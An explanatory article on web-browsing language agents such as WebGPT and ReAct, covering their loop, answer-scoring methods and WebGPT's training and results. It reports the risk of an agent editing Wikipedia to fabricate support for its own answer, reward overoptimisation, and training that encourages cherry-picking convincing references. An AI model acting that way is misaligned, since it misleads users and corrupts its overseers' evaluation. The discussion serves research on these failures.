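# Browsing agents such as WebGPT and ReAct: how they combine reasoning with web search, and what their tests can show

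## What a browsing agent is and how its answers are scored

A browsing agent is a language model that searches the web and reads pages before it answers a question. The model issues search and reading commands, software carries them out and returns the resulting text, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. Two early systems set the pattern. WebGPT, developed at OpenAI (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), browsed the live web through a text-only browser. ReAct, developed at Princeton and Google (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), alternated written reasoning with searches of Wikipedia. Commercial chatbots now search routinely. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and found that the share of replies involving a web search was rising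 on all four.

### Answering from memory, and retrieving once

A model trained on a very large body of text stores much of that text's content in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its parametric knowledge is what it can state from these parameters alone. This knowledge goes out of date, is patchy on obscure subjects, and is hard to inspect or correct.

The gaps are hard to spot because the model often fills them with something plausible. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular chatbots also each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's dissertation. Researchers call plausible false answers like these hallucinations. Part of the explanation is statistical, because nothing about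 a person predicts their birthday, so a model can only have memorised it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

One remedy is to give the model relevant documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of up to 100 words. For each question, their system retrieved the few passages that best matched it, and a language model then wrote an answer using the question and those passages. The system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, a standard set of short factual questions. A far larger "closed-book" model, which had no documents to consult, scored 34.5%.

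Retrieval-augmented generation in this form searches once, using the question as the query. This fails on multi-hop questions, which require joining facts from two or more passages. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of asking which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The Wikipedia article on the ride does not mention the country, so a reader has to learn that Mack Rides built it and then look up that company, which the question does not name.

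In their alternative, the model wrote one sentence of reasoning, that sentence became the next search query, and the process repeated. With GPT-3 as the model, this found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the needed paragraphs than a single retrieval did, across four question sets. Answers improved on three of the four. On the fourth, GPT-3 did about as well without retrieval, which the researchers thought was probably because the model already contained the needed information.

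### The loop

Yao and colleagues supply a convenient notation for what a browsing agent does. At step t the agent receives an observation o_t, which is whatever text the environment returns. It then takes an action a_t, such as a search, a click or a final answer. Its context is everything it can see at that moment:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

The agent chooses each action using a policy π(a_t | c_t), which assigns a probability to each possible action a_t given the context c_t. In a browsing agent, the language model is the policy.

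Take an invented question: in which town was the architect of the Skerrow lighthouse born?

| t | Observation o_t | Action a_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question | Search for "Skerrow lighthouse architect" |
| 2 | A page on the lighthouse, which names Ada Renwick as its architect | Search for "Ada Renwick architect birthplace" |
| 3 | A short biography, which gives her birthplace as Calderhaven | Answer "Calderhaven" |

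When the agent picks its second action, its context is (o_1, a_1, o_2). Renwick's name first appears in o_2, so the agent needed o_2 to write the second query, unless it could already identify her. For the same reason, an early mistake can cause later ones. If the first search had returned a page about a different lighthouse, the second would have been about the wrong architect.

The full record of such a run is a trajectory. In ReAct it also includes thoughts, which are text the model writes to itself ("now I need Renwick's birthplace"). Thoughts add to the context but don't affect the outside world. The scaffold is the software around the model, including its tools, step limits, memory handling and any helper agents. Scaffolds vary a good deal, so a score reflects both the model and its scaffold. For example, *HyperBrowseComp* (Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues, 2026), a test of 423 hard questions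 in 13 languages, allowed most of its agents up to 25 steps, while the experiments in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test built on recent events, allowed 250.

A chatbot first has to decide whether to search at all, and models differ widely in how often they do. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each of the four companies, GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. More searching did not reliably improve answers. On the prompts where Claude chose to search, its answers averaged 3.29 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 3.41 for the same prompts with search switched off. For the other three models, the searches they chose to make did improve factuality.

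Developers can get a model to behave like this in several ways. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples before the real question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out its intermediate reasoning before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as records of people using a browser, so that it becomes more likely to do what those people did.

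Reinforcement learning lets a model act, scores the result with a number called the reward, and adjusts the model to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Formally, it seeks a policy (a way of choosing actions) that maximises the expected value of r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + γ²r_{t+3} + …, where γ, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a field moving from prompting and fine-tuning towards reinforcement learning. The reward depends on how answers are scored, so a flaw in the scoring method can affect what the agent learns as well as its test results.

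### Three ways to score an answer

Exact match is the scoring method that takes the least effort. *SQuAD* (2016), a set of reading-comprehension questions, defines it as the percentage of answers that match any one of the reference answers exactly, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Human answers to the SQuAD test questions scored only 77.0%, mostly because of differences in wording such as "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough".

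Language models lose more points under exact match because they tend to answer in phrases and sentences. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, marked 1,288 model answers by hand and compared their verdicts with exact match. The correlation averaged 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For example, an answer of "93.5%" scored zero if the reference was "93.5". Yao and colleagues read samples of answers that exact match had marked wrong. They judged that 29% of ReAct's answers and 28% of those from plain chain-of-thought prompting were correct but worded differently from the reference. They also found that some reference answers were out of date, so an agent that looks up the current answer can be marked wrong.

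Nearly all of these errors are correct answers marked wrong. In *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but fail to output, 669 answers about one type of fact matched the reference exactly, and an estimated 2,757 more were correct but worded differently. Exact match would have accepted about a fifth of the correct answers and essentially no wrong ones. If the reference answers are correct, an exact-match score is best read as a lower bound on accuracy.

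Many questions have no short reference answer. For these, researchers can show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. An agent's score is how often people prefer its answer. Nakano and colleagues had their agent quote passages from the pages it read, because judging factual accuracy without sources is difficult and often takes expertise.

Preference votes can also miss flaws in an answer. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who had put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Winning was associated with supporting citations (a coefficient of 0.285, where zero would mean no association) and almost as strongly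 with irrelevant ones (0.273). These are correlations, and the researchers do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. When three experts re-judged 100 of the comparisons, they agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from random voting.

Recent tests with short answers mostly use another language model to mark responses. This judge is given the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, and marks the response right or wrong. The best judge that Ho and colleagues tried had a correlation of 0.85 with human verdicts. It did well on numbers and less well on job titles. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, a model judge agreed with human raters in 88.3% of cases. It failed an answer that the humans passed in 10.8% of cases, for instance when the answer was correct but underspecified, and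 passed an answer that they failed in 0.9%. The choice of judge may matter little when the reference answer is short and clear. Aji and colleagues let each model mark its own answers, and trying other judges changed the overall results by at most 0.80 percentage points.

Judging a whole trajectory is harder. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) measured how often 14 evaluators based on language models passed a failed attempt. The rate was 12.4% on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23–26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. It is less clear whether stronger agents fool judges more often. In one comparison, the strongest agent's failures were the most convincing, but on a second dataset, stronger agents tended to fool judges less often.

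Exact match and the usual model judge also reward guessing. Both give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. An agent that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure.

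### Four attempts at the same question

A model's output is partly random, so an agent can answer a question correctly on one attempt and fail on the next. Testers often run each question four times and report one of two figures. Avg@4 is the mean accuracy over the four attempts. Pass@4 is the share of questions that the agent gets right at least once. An agent that answers every question correctly on two of the four attempts has an avg@4 of 50% and a pass@4 of 100%. If it instead gets half the questions right on every attempt and never gets the rest right, both figures are 50%.

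If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^4, or about 68% when p = 0.25. This measure, called pass@k for k attempts, comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which also shows how to estimate it from a larger number of attempts. If m of n attempts are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses that this assumes the attempts are independent.

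The two figures can differ widely. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, the model MiniMax M2.5 had an avg@4 of 60.4% and a pass@4 of 73.0% on BrowseComp, a set of hard browsing questions. Avg@4 is closer to what a user gets, since a user with four different answers has no answer key to pick out the right one.

### Correct answers and found answers

The scores described so far measure how good the answer is, not whether the agent found it by searching. On Natural Questions, the system built by Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. It did so by drawing on knowledge stored in its parameters or on partial clues in the passages. Similarly, a browsing agent that already remembered Ada Renwick's birthplace could answer "Calderhaven" at once, or run a single search to confirm it, and would score the same as one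 that needed to search to find the answer.

To address the second question, testers can run the test closed-book, with all search tools removed, and see which questions models still answer correctly. Aji and colleagues gave their original 500 questions to seven models without internet access. For 121 of them, at least one model answered correctly, and the researchers dropped the 77 whose correct answers looked least like lucky guesses.

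Testers can also check what the agent retrieved. BrowseComp-Plus, which *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) uses to evaluate search tools, has 830 questions and a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents. Humans verified the labels that mark which documents support each answer, so testers can measure evidence recall, the fraction of those supporting documents that the agent retrieved at any point in its trajectory. Evidence recall doesn't measure whether the agent used the documents, because an agent may have the right page in its context and still answer from memory.

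## How WebGPT browses and how it was trained

WebGPT saves passages from web pages while it browses, then writes its answer with only the question and those passages in its context. Making an agent copy out its evidence in this way is one way to find out what its answer rests on. Nakano and colleagues made WebGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 in three sizes (760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters). Jacob Hilton, one of the project's leaders, spent the first half of 2022 on a version that could hold a conversation. According to Patrick's interview with Hilton, *AI Safety Concepts Writeup*, that version eventually became ChatGPT.

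### One episode, from question to answer

An episode is one run from a question to a finished answer. At each step, the software gives the model a text summary of the browser's current state, and the model replies with one command. Nakano and colleagues give an example summary for the question "How can I train the crows in my neighborhood to bring me gifts?"

| Part of the summary | Contents |
|---|---|
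| Question | The crow question in full |
| Quotes | One passage so far, from a website about birds |
| Past actions | A search for "how to train crows to bring you gifts", a click on the bird website, a quote, a step back |
| Title | Search results for that query |
| Scrollbar | The current position on the page |
| Text | Search results, each with a numbered link and an extract |
| Actions left | 96 |

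The model has used four of its 100 actions and now has to choose the next one from a short list.

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search, with a query | Sends the query to Microsoft's Bing search engine and shows the results |
| Clicked on link, with a number | Opens that link |
| Find in page, with some text | Scrolls to the next place where the text occurs |
| Quote, with some text | Saves the text as a reference if it occurs on the page |
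| Scrolled down or Scrolled up, with 1, 2 or 3 | Scrolls that many times |
| Top | Returns to the top of the page |
| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End: Answer | Ends browsing and starts the answering phase |
| End: Nonsense, or End: Controversial | Ends browsing without an answer |

Any other text is an invalid action, which only uses up a step. The model therefore writes no reasoning while it browses, whereas ReAct writes out its thoughts. The trajectory shows that the model went back to the search results after quoting the bird website, but not why.

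After every command, the software discards the model's context and replaces it with a new summary, s_t. WebGPT chooses its next action from this summary alone, not from every observation and action so far, so its policy is π(a_t | s_t). If the model reads a useful sentence and scrolls past it without quoting it, that sentence is no longer in its context. The list of past actions still shows that the model opened the page, but not what it found there. The advantage is that the context grows by only a line or a quote at each step, even when the model opens dozens of long pages.

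Most later web agents keep much more context than WebGPT. According to *M²* (2026), a study of memory in such agents, the context usually contains the complete history of thoughts and actions plus the most recent pages, so it grows with every step. Some newer search agents have moved back towards short summaries. *AgentFold* (2025) rebuilds the context at each step from the question, summaries of earlier steps and the latest interaction. In *ReSum* (2025), a separate tool condenses the history from time to time, and in *Traverse* (2026), the agent itself decides when to write a memory and reset its context. A language model writes the summary in all three, whereas WebGPT's software assembles it by fixed rules, so WebGPT's model can choose which page text to keep only by using the Quote command.

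To save a quote, the model types out the passage, or just its beginning and end. The software checks that the passage occurs on the current page, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, so the model can't invent a quotation. The software then stores the passage with the page's title and domain name. Browsing stops when the model issues an End command, runs out of actions, or reaches a limit on the total length of its quotes.

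The answering phase begins when the model ends browsing with "Answer" or hits one of the limits, as long as it has saved at least one quote. The model then sees the question followed by the numbered quotes, and writes a paragraph or more that cites them by number. The software doesn't force the answer to follow the quotes, so only training can discourage the model from adding things from memory.

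### How pages reach the model

WebGPT browses the live web but receives each page as simplified text. The software runs the page through Readability.js, a Mozilla tool that simplifies HTML, and converts the result to plain text. Links become numbered markers that include the name of the destination site if it differs from the current one. The software replaces images with their text descriptions, if they have any, and extracts the text from PDFs. If a page fails to load, the model gets an error message.

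Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit users had already answered them, so an agent could find the original thread. To prevent this, the software removed every search result and link that led to reddit.com or quora.com. It also blocked any page that shared a sequence of ten words with the question, or with the reference answer where one existed.

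The ten-word rule should catch a thread that another site has copied word for word, but it would miss a paraphrase. A question of fewer than ten words can't trigger the rule unless there is also a reference answer to match. For a separate test on trivia questions, Nakano and colleagues also blocked trivia websites.

### Live access to the web

The model had live web access during both training and testing, and Nakano and colleagues discuss the risks. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer. Even without a human demonstration, if the model happened to do this during reinforcement learning and received a higher reward, training would make it more likely to do so again.

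Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, because the model could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and because GPT-3 seemed far too weak to get around those limits. When it announced the system, OpenAI acknowledged that even these two actions can have side effects and that the risk increases with a model's capability. Nakano and colleagues therefore argued that developers of more capable models should face a heavier burden of proof before connecting them to the web, even just for training.

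OpenAI has since stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the decision followed a series of incidents. The models now train with a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

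### Demonstrations and comparisons

GPT-3 had to be trained on the format of the browser's commands before it could use the browser. Nakano and colleagues paid contractors to answer questions using the same browser through a graphical interface. The interface gave them almost the same information and actions that the model would have, but left out the list of past actions because people could remember what they had just done. The contractors produced 6,209 demonstrations, each taking about 15 minutes. ELI5 supplied 92% of the questions, and the rest included trivia, school science and requests to fact-check an answer.

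The first training method, behaviour cloning, is supervised fine-tuning on these demonstrations. The model receives the summary from each step and learns to produce the command the person issued. A model trained only this way is unlikely to become much better than the people it copies, so the contractors also compared pairs of answers to the same question, most of them written by models at various stages of training. They made 21,548 comparisons, at about ten minutes each, and 98% were on ELI5 questions.

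To compare two answers, the contractor rated how trustworthy each answer's references were, marked how well they supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. The instructions put unsupported claims first among the things to consider, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the core question. But for most of the project the detailed marking was optional in nine out of ten comparisons, and training used only the verdict of better, worse or equally good. Nakano and colleagues tried training on some of the other ratings as well, but this did not significantly improve the reward model's accuracy.

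Contractors counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge. They did not research the facts themselves, so a false claim with a convincing source could pass. Five of the 56 contractors supplied about half of all the data. When two contractors judged the same pair of answers, they agreed 73% of the time, with half an agreement counted when one chose a tie and the other preferred an answer.

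### From votes to a reward

The second method uses these votes to train a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer with its references and outputs a single number r as the answer's score. It follows *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which an OpenAI team trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Nakano and colleagues started with the cloned model, removed its last layer, which predicts the next piece of text, and trained the model to output a score instead.

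The scores are meaningful only in relation to each other. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is called the sigmoid. Equal scores give σ(0) = 50%, and a lead of one point gives σ(1), or about 73%. A preference rate p corresponds to a lead of ln(p/(1 − p)) points, so if people prefer A 68% of the time, A's lead is ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75 points.

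Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss −ln σ(r_preferred − r_other) on each comparison. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, in which case training changes the scores more. A tie counts as half a preference for each answer, which pulls the two scores together. The team trained the final reward models on about 16,000 comparisons and kept the other 5,500 for evaluation.

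### Reinforcement learning

The third method trains the cloned model further so that its answers score higher. The model runs an episode on a new question, the reward model scores the finished answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the cloned model's parameters. PPO limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour.

A reward model is only an approximation of human judgement, and a model that pursues its score too hard can end up with answers that score well and that people like less. This is called overoptimisation. As a precaution, Nakano and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. Following the form that Stiennon and colleagues used, the total reward for question x and output y is

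R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π_RL(y | x) / π_BC(y | x)]

where π_RL is the model in training and π_BC is the cloned model it started from. The penalty increases when the model produces output that the cloned model would have found unlikely. Its average size, leaving aside β, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how far the new model has moved. Stiennon and colleagues wanted this term to keep the model's outputs varied, and close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to judge.

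In WebGPT, β was 0.02. Nakano and colleagues stopped training the largest model at a divergence of about 12 nats per episode (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural), so the penalty was then about 0.24 reward points. They found that stopping early could partly replace careful tuning of β. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later reported a similar result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In their experiments, the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better trade-off, although they warn that this could depend on the training settings.

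During training, WebGPT's reward depended at least as much on how it wrote up its quotes as on how well it had searched for them. Answering explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, even though it took far fewer steps. The team therefore had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotes after each episode, each with its own reward, which roughly halved the number of episodes that training needed.

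### Best-of-n

The fourth method, best-of-n or rejection sampling, involves no further training. The model attempts the same question n times, the reward model scores the answers, and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. Nakano and colleagues used n = 4, 16 and 64. The extra computation happens when someone asks a question. With a limit of 100 actions per attempt, best-of-64 takes up to 6,400 browsing actions to produce one answer.

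The winning answer may have won partly because the reward model overrated it, so its score is a poor measure of its quality. The team therefore trained a second, "validation" reward model on separate comparisons to judge the winners. To avoid generating 64 new answers for every measurement, they generated N answers once and ranked them from worst to best by the first reward model's score. The answer in position i wins a random group of n if it is in the group and the other n − 1 answers all rank below it. The chance of this is C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n). With three answers and n = 2, for example, the best answer wins two of the three possible pairs, the middle one wins one, and the worst wins none. Averaging the validation scores with these weights gives the winner's expected validation score, which predicted human preferences well up to n = 64.

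Doubling the number of demonstrations raised the cloned model's validation score by about 0.13 points, and doubling its number of parameters raised it by roughly 0.09. If the trend for demonstrations continued, a gain of 0.75 points would take almost six doublings, or more than 50 times as many demonstrations.

### Why 64 attempts beat reinforcement learning

In Nakano and colleagues' tests, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter cloned model 68% of the time. They preferred the reinforcement learning model's answers to the cloned model's 58% of the time. These results correspond to leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward scale. If these leads can be subtracted, best-of-64 would beat the reinforcement learning model about 61% of the time. Applying best-of-n to the reinforcement learning model gave little improvement over best-of-n alone.

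Both methods optimize the same reward model's score. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the difference but do not test them separately. One is that 64 attempts use more computation than one. Another is that an agent can't know in advance which websites will be useful, and with many attempts it can visit far more of them and choose between the results with hindsight. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an explanation of best-of-n that uses WebGPT as its example, also suggests that browsing many more websites was perhaps part of the advantage.

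*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that supports its answers with quotations but does not browse. The system sent each question to Google unchanged, so the model never chose a query or a link. Human raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quotation supported it.

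| GopherCite version | Good answers, Natural Questions subset | Good answers, ELI5 subset |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Supervised model, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of several | 74.8% (of 64) | 66.9% (of 16) |

With GopherCite, picking the best of 64 answers again beat reinforcement learning with a single answer, so the advantage doesn't require an agent that decides where to browse. Reading more pages may still have contributed, because GopherCite's attempts cycled through different search results. Combining reinforcement learning with picking the best of 64 lowered the score on one set of questions and raised it on the other. Neither change is clear, because each set had about 120 questions and the margins of error were six or seven percentage points.

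Nakano and colleagues also suspected overoptimisation. Their reward model had learned mainly from answers by cloned and best-of-n models, which may have made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. This could partly explain why combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n helped so little. Another possible reason is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts less varied, so best-of-n has less to choose from.

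Measured by KL divergence from the original model's distribution of answers, best-of-n optimised less than reinforcement learning. Its divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 nats for n = 64, compared with about 12 for WebGPT's reinforcement learning. But Gao and colleagues show that this comparison can mislead. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure "true" quality cheaply, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to improve the answers, and also far more before it started making them worse. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the imitation reward model, the results looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak of true quality.

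That makes it less likely that reinforcement learning underperformed in WebGPT because it is inherently worse at using an imperfect reward model. The explanations based on extra attempts and unpredictable websites fit better, but Gao and colleagues' models answered prompts without browsing, so their experiments can't show which explanation is right. Tuning may also have contributed, since reinforcement learning has many more settings to get right. The choice of baseline certainly mattered, because careful tuning of the cloned model had already closed much of the initial gap between it and the reinforcement learning model.

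Nakano and colleagues ran their main tests on three cloned models, using best-of-n without reinforcement learning. The smallest model got 4 attempts, the middle one 16 and the largest 64, which made good use of each model's computing budget.

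## What WebGPT's results showed and what they left untested

Nakano and colleagues tested WebGPT on long questions from Reddit and on two sets of short questions. The tests differed in which version of the model they used, what they compared it with and who judged the answers.

| Test | WebGPT version | Comparison | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5, against demonstrators | 175B, best of 64 | Contractors using the same browser | Contractors with detailed instructions, who saw the references | WebGPT preferred 56% of the time |
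| ELI5, against Reddit | 175B, best of 64, citations removed | Highest-voted Reddit answer | New contractors with brief instructions | WebGPT preferred 69% of the time |
| TruthfulQA | 175B, best of 64 | GPT-3 | Human judges for WebGPT, an automatic metric for GPT-3 | 75% true, 54% true and informative |
| TriviaQA | 175B cloned model, one attempt | GPT-3 without WebGPT's output | Exact match | 69.5%, against 58.7% |

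### Human preference on Reddit questions

Contractors compared the best-of-64 model's answers with the demonstrators' using the same procedure that had produced the training comparisons. They preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points on the reward scale. The best-of-64 model leads the cloned model by about 0.75 points, so if these leads can be subtracted, the cloned model alone would have beaten the demonstrators only about 37% of the time. This fits Nakano and colleagues' view that human feedback was essential for beating the demonstrators.

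The team designed the comparison with Reddit answers to better reflect what an ordinary reader would think. They removed WebGPT's citations, because Reddit answers rarely have any, and hired contractors who had never seen the detailed criteria. These contractors had to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them.

WebGPT won this comparison by more, but Nakano and colleagues consider it less meaningful. The judges had no references to check the answers against, and their instructions were so brief that it is unclear what standard each judge applied. WebGPT also writes in a different style from Reddit users, which made it easier for the judges to guess where an answer came from, and they could not follow links in the Reddit answers. People post on ELI5 to get an original, simple explanation, but the judges were not scoring answers on that. Many questions there also get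 only a few low-effort replies.

The comparison with demonstrators also has a weakness. The reward model learned from judges who used these same criteria, and it then picked the best of WebGPT's 64 answers, while each demonstrator wrote one. The 56% result therefore shows that WebGPT did well by the standard it was optimised for. On factual accuracy alone, the judges rated it about level with the demonstrators.

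A model can also beat Reddit answers without a browser. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired experts in seven fields to compare highly upvoted Reddit answers with answers from a version of GPT-3 that had no web access. On average, the experts preferred GPT-3 62% of the time, with a high of 90% in law and economics and a low of 24% in history. This study and WebGPT's used different questions and judges, so the 62% isn't directly comparable to WebGPT's 69%. But since GPT-3 could win without searching, WebGPT's win over Reddit is weak evidence that searching helped.

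### ELI5 as a test

Several months before WebGPT, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) reported serious problems with ELI5 in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. Their system, which wrote answers from Wikipedia passages it retrieved, reached the top of the public leaderboard. They then replaced the retrieved passages with random ones. Human judges preferred the answers based on retrieved passages by 40% to 33% with one setting, but preferred those based on random passages by 37% to 31% with another, and the rest were ties. The system apparently made almost no use of what it retrieved.

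One likely reason is that it had already seen most of the questions. Krishna and colleagues took 300 questions from the validation set, which is supposed to be separate from the training set, and had crowdworkers compare each with the most similar training questions. For 81% of them, the training set contained at least one paraphrase.

ROUGE-L, the usual automatic metric, was also nearly useless. It measures how much of an answer's wording appears in the same order in a reference answer. Copying the question five times scored 20.0 on the validation set, above two published retrieval systems at 16.1 and 18.5. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 24.4, higher than the 21.2 for answers written by people, even though judges preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

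Nakano and colleagues relied on human comparisons instead of the metric. The overlap probably also matters less for WebGPT, because it trained on only 5,711 ELI5 demonstrations, whereas the full training set has about 273,000 examples. But GPT-3's original training data may have included the Reddit threads. Xu, Song and colleagues had the same worry about their version of GPT-3, so they collected newer questions.

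The WebGPT experiments lack an equivalent of the random-passage test. Nakano and colleagues did not report how the same model does on ELI5 without browsing, or with irrelevant quotes. So their ELI5 results don't show how much the quality of the answers depended on what WebGPT found, rather than on what GPT-3 already knew and how well it wrote.

### What browsing added on trivia

The test on TriviaQA, a set of short questions from trivia websites, comes closest to isolating the effect of browsing. WebGPT writes paragraphs, which exact-match scoring would count as wrong, so the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on 256 questions to turn WebGPT's output into a short answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 in the same way without WebGPT's output.

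| TriviaQA questions | GPT-3 alone | GPT-3 with WebGPT's output | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58.7% | 69.5% | 10.8 |
| Question overlaps with the training set | 75.9% | 86.3% | 10.4 |
| Neither question nor answer overlaps | 39.0% | 52.4% | 13.4 |

"Overlap" here means overlap with TriviaQA's own training set. These models were trained on only a few hundred questions from that set, too few to explain why GPT-3 alone did so much better on the overlapping questions. More likely, those questions concern popular facts, which would have appeared many times in the ordinary text GPT-3 was trained on.

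Browsing helped most where GPT-3's memory was weakest, as expected if the searches were supplying missing facts. But GPT-3 could already answer well over half of all the questions without browsing, so WebGPT's score of 69.5%, taken alone, would greatly overstate how much it had looked up. UnitedQA-E, an existing system with no live web access, scored 68.9% overall and 44.3% on the questions with no overlap. WebGPT used far more computation than UnitedQA-E but was trained much less on trivia.

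### Misconceptions and unreliable sources

TruthfulQA consists of short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. Judges score each answer for informativeness as well as truth, because a model could otherwise do well by declining to answer. One version of GPT-3, given a prompt meant to make it helpful, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer.

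All three sizes of WebGPT gave true answers, and answers that were both true and informative, more often than any GPT-3 model but less often than people. Larger WebGPT models also gave more answers that were both true and informative, but larger GPT-3 models did not. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time. Some of that gap arose because the team cut answers to 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and deleted any unfinished sentence. This left about 3% of answers blank, and a blank answer counted as true but uninformative.

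Nakano and colleagues think WebGPT repeats fewer misconceptions than GPT-3 because Bing filters its results and because the contractors' instructions favoured reliable sources. That is plausible, but WebGPT also differs from GPT-3 in its fine-tuning and its use of best-of-n, and the test doesn't separate these possible causes. The team did not directly test whether WebGPT hallucinates less than GPT-3, because contractors struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

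Some of WebGPT's sources on TruthfulQA were very poor. Asked whether you will succeed if you dream of doing something and make a wish, WebGPT used an unreliable source to answer that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the failure and don't say how often it happened. They suspect it happened because TruthfulQA's questions are unlike the ELI5 questions WebGPT trained on, and they suggest training on deliberately misleading questions.

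### Judging an answer by its references

The contractors whose votes trained WebGPT judged whether each claim had support, not whether it was true. Nakano and colleagues argue that support is much easier to judge than truth, and that clear instructions for judging it are easier to write. Judges then agree more often, so the model needs less data to learn from them. They add that readers can follow up the sources.

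Training on these judgements seems to have kept WebGPT close to its quotes. In a manual check reported in *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023), WebGPT's documents supported 95% of the sentences in its answers. When GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a smaller open model, answered from the same documents, the figures were 85% and 61%.

An answer can match its quotes and still mislead. Suppose that eight trials of a sleeping remedy found no benefit and two found a large one. An agent that quotes only the two favourable trials can support every sentence it writes, and a judge who sees only those quotes won't know about the other eight. If judges prefer confident answers to mixed ones, the reward model will learn to score confident answers higher. Best-of-64 could then make this worse, because it gives the agent 64 chances to produce a convincing selection of quotes.

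Nakano and colleagues concede that their procedure encourages models to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", and they expect the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggest, but did not try, a remedy similar to debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Models would learn to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the example, an opposing model would be rewarded for finding the eight unfavourable trials.

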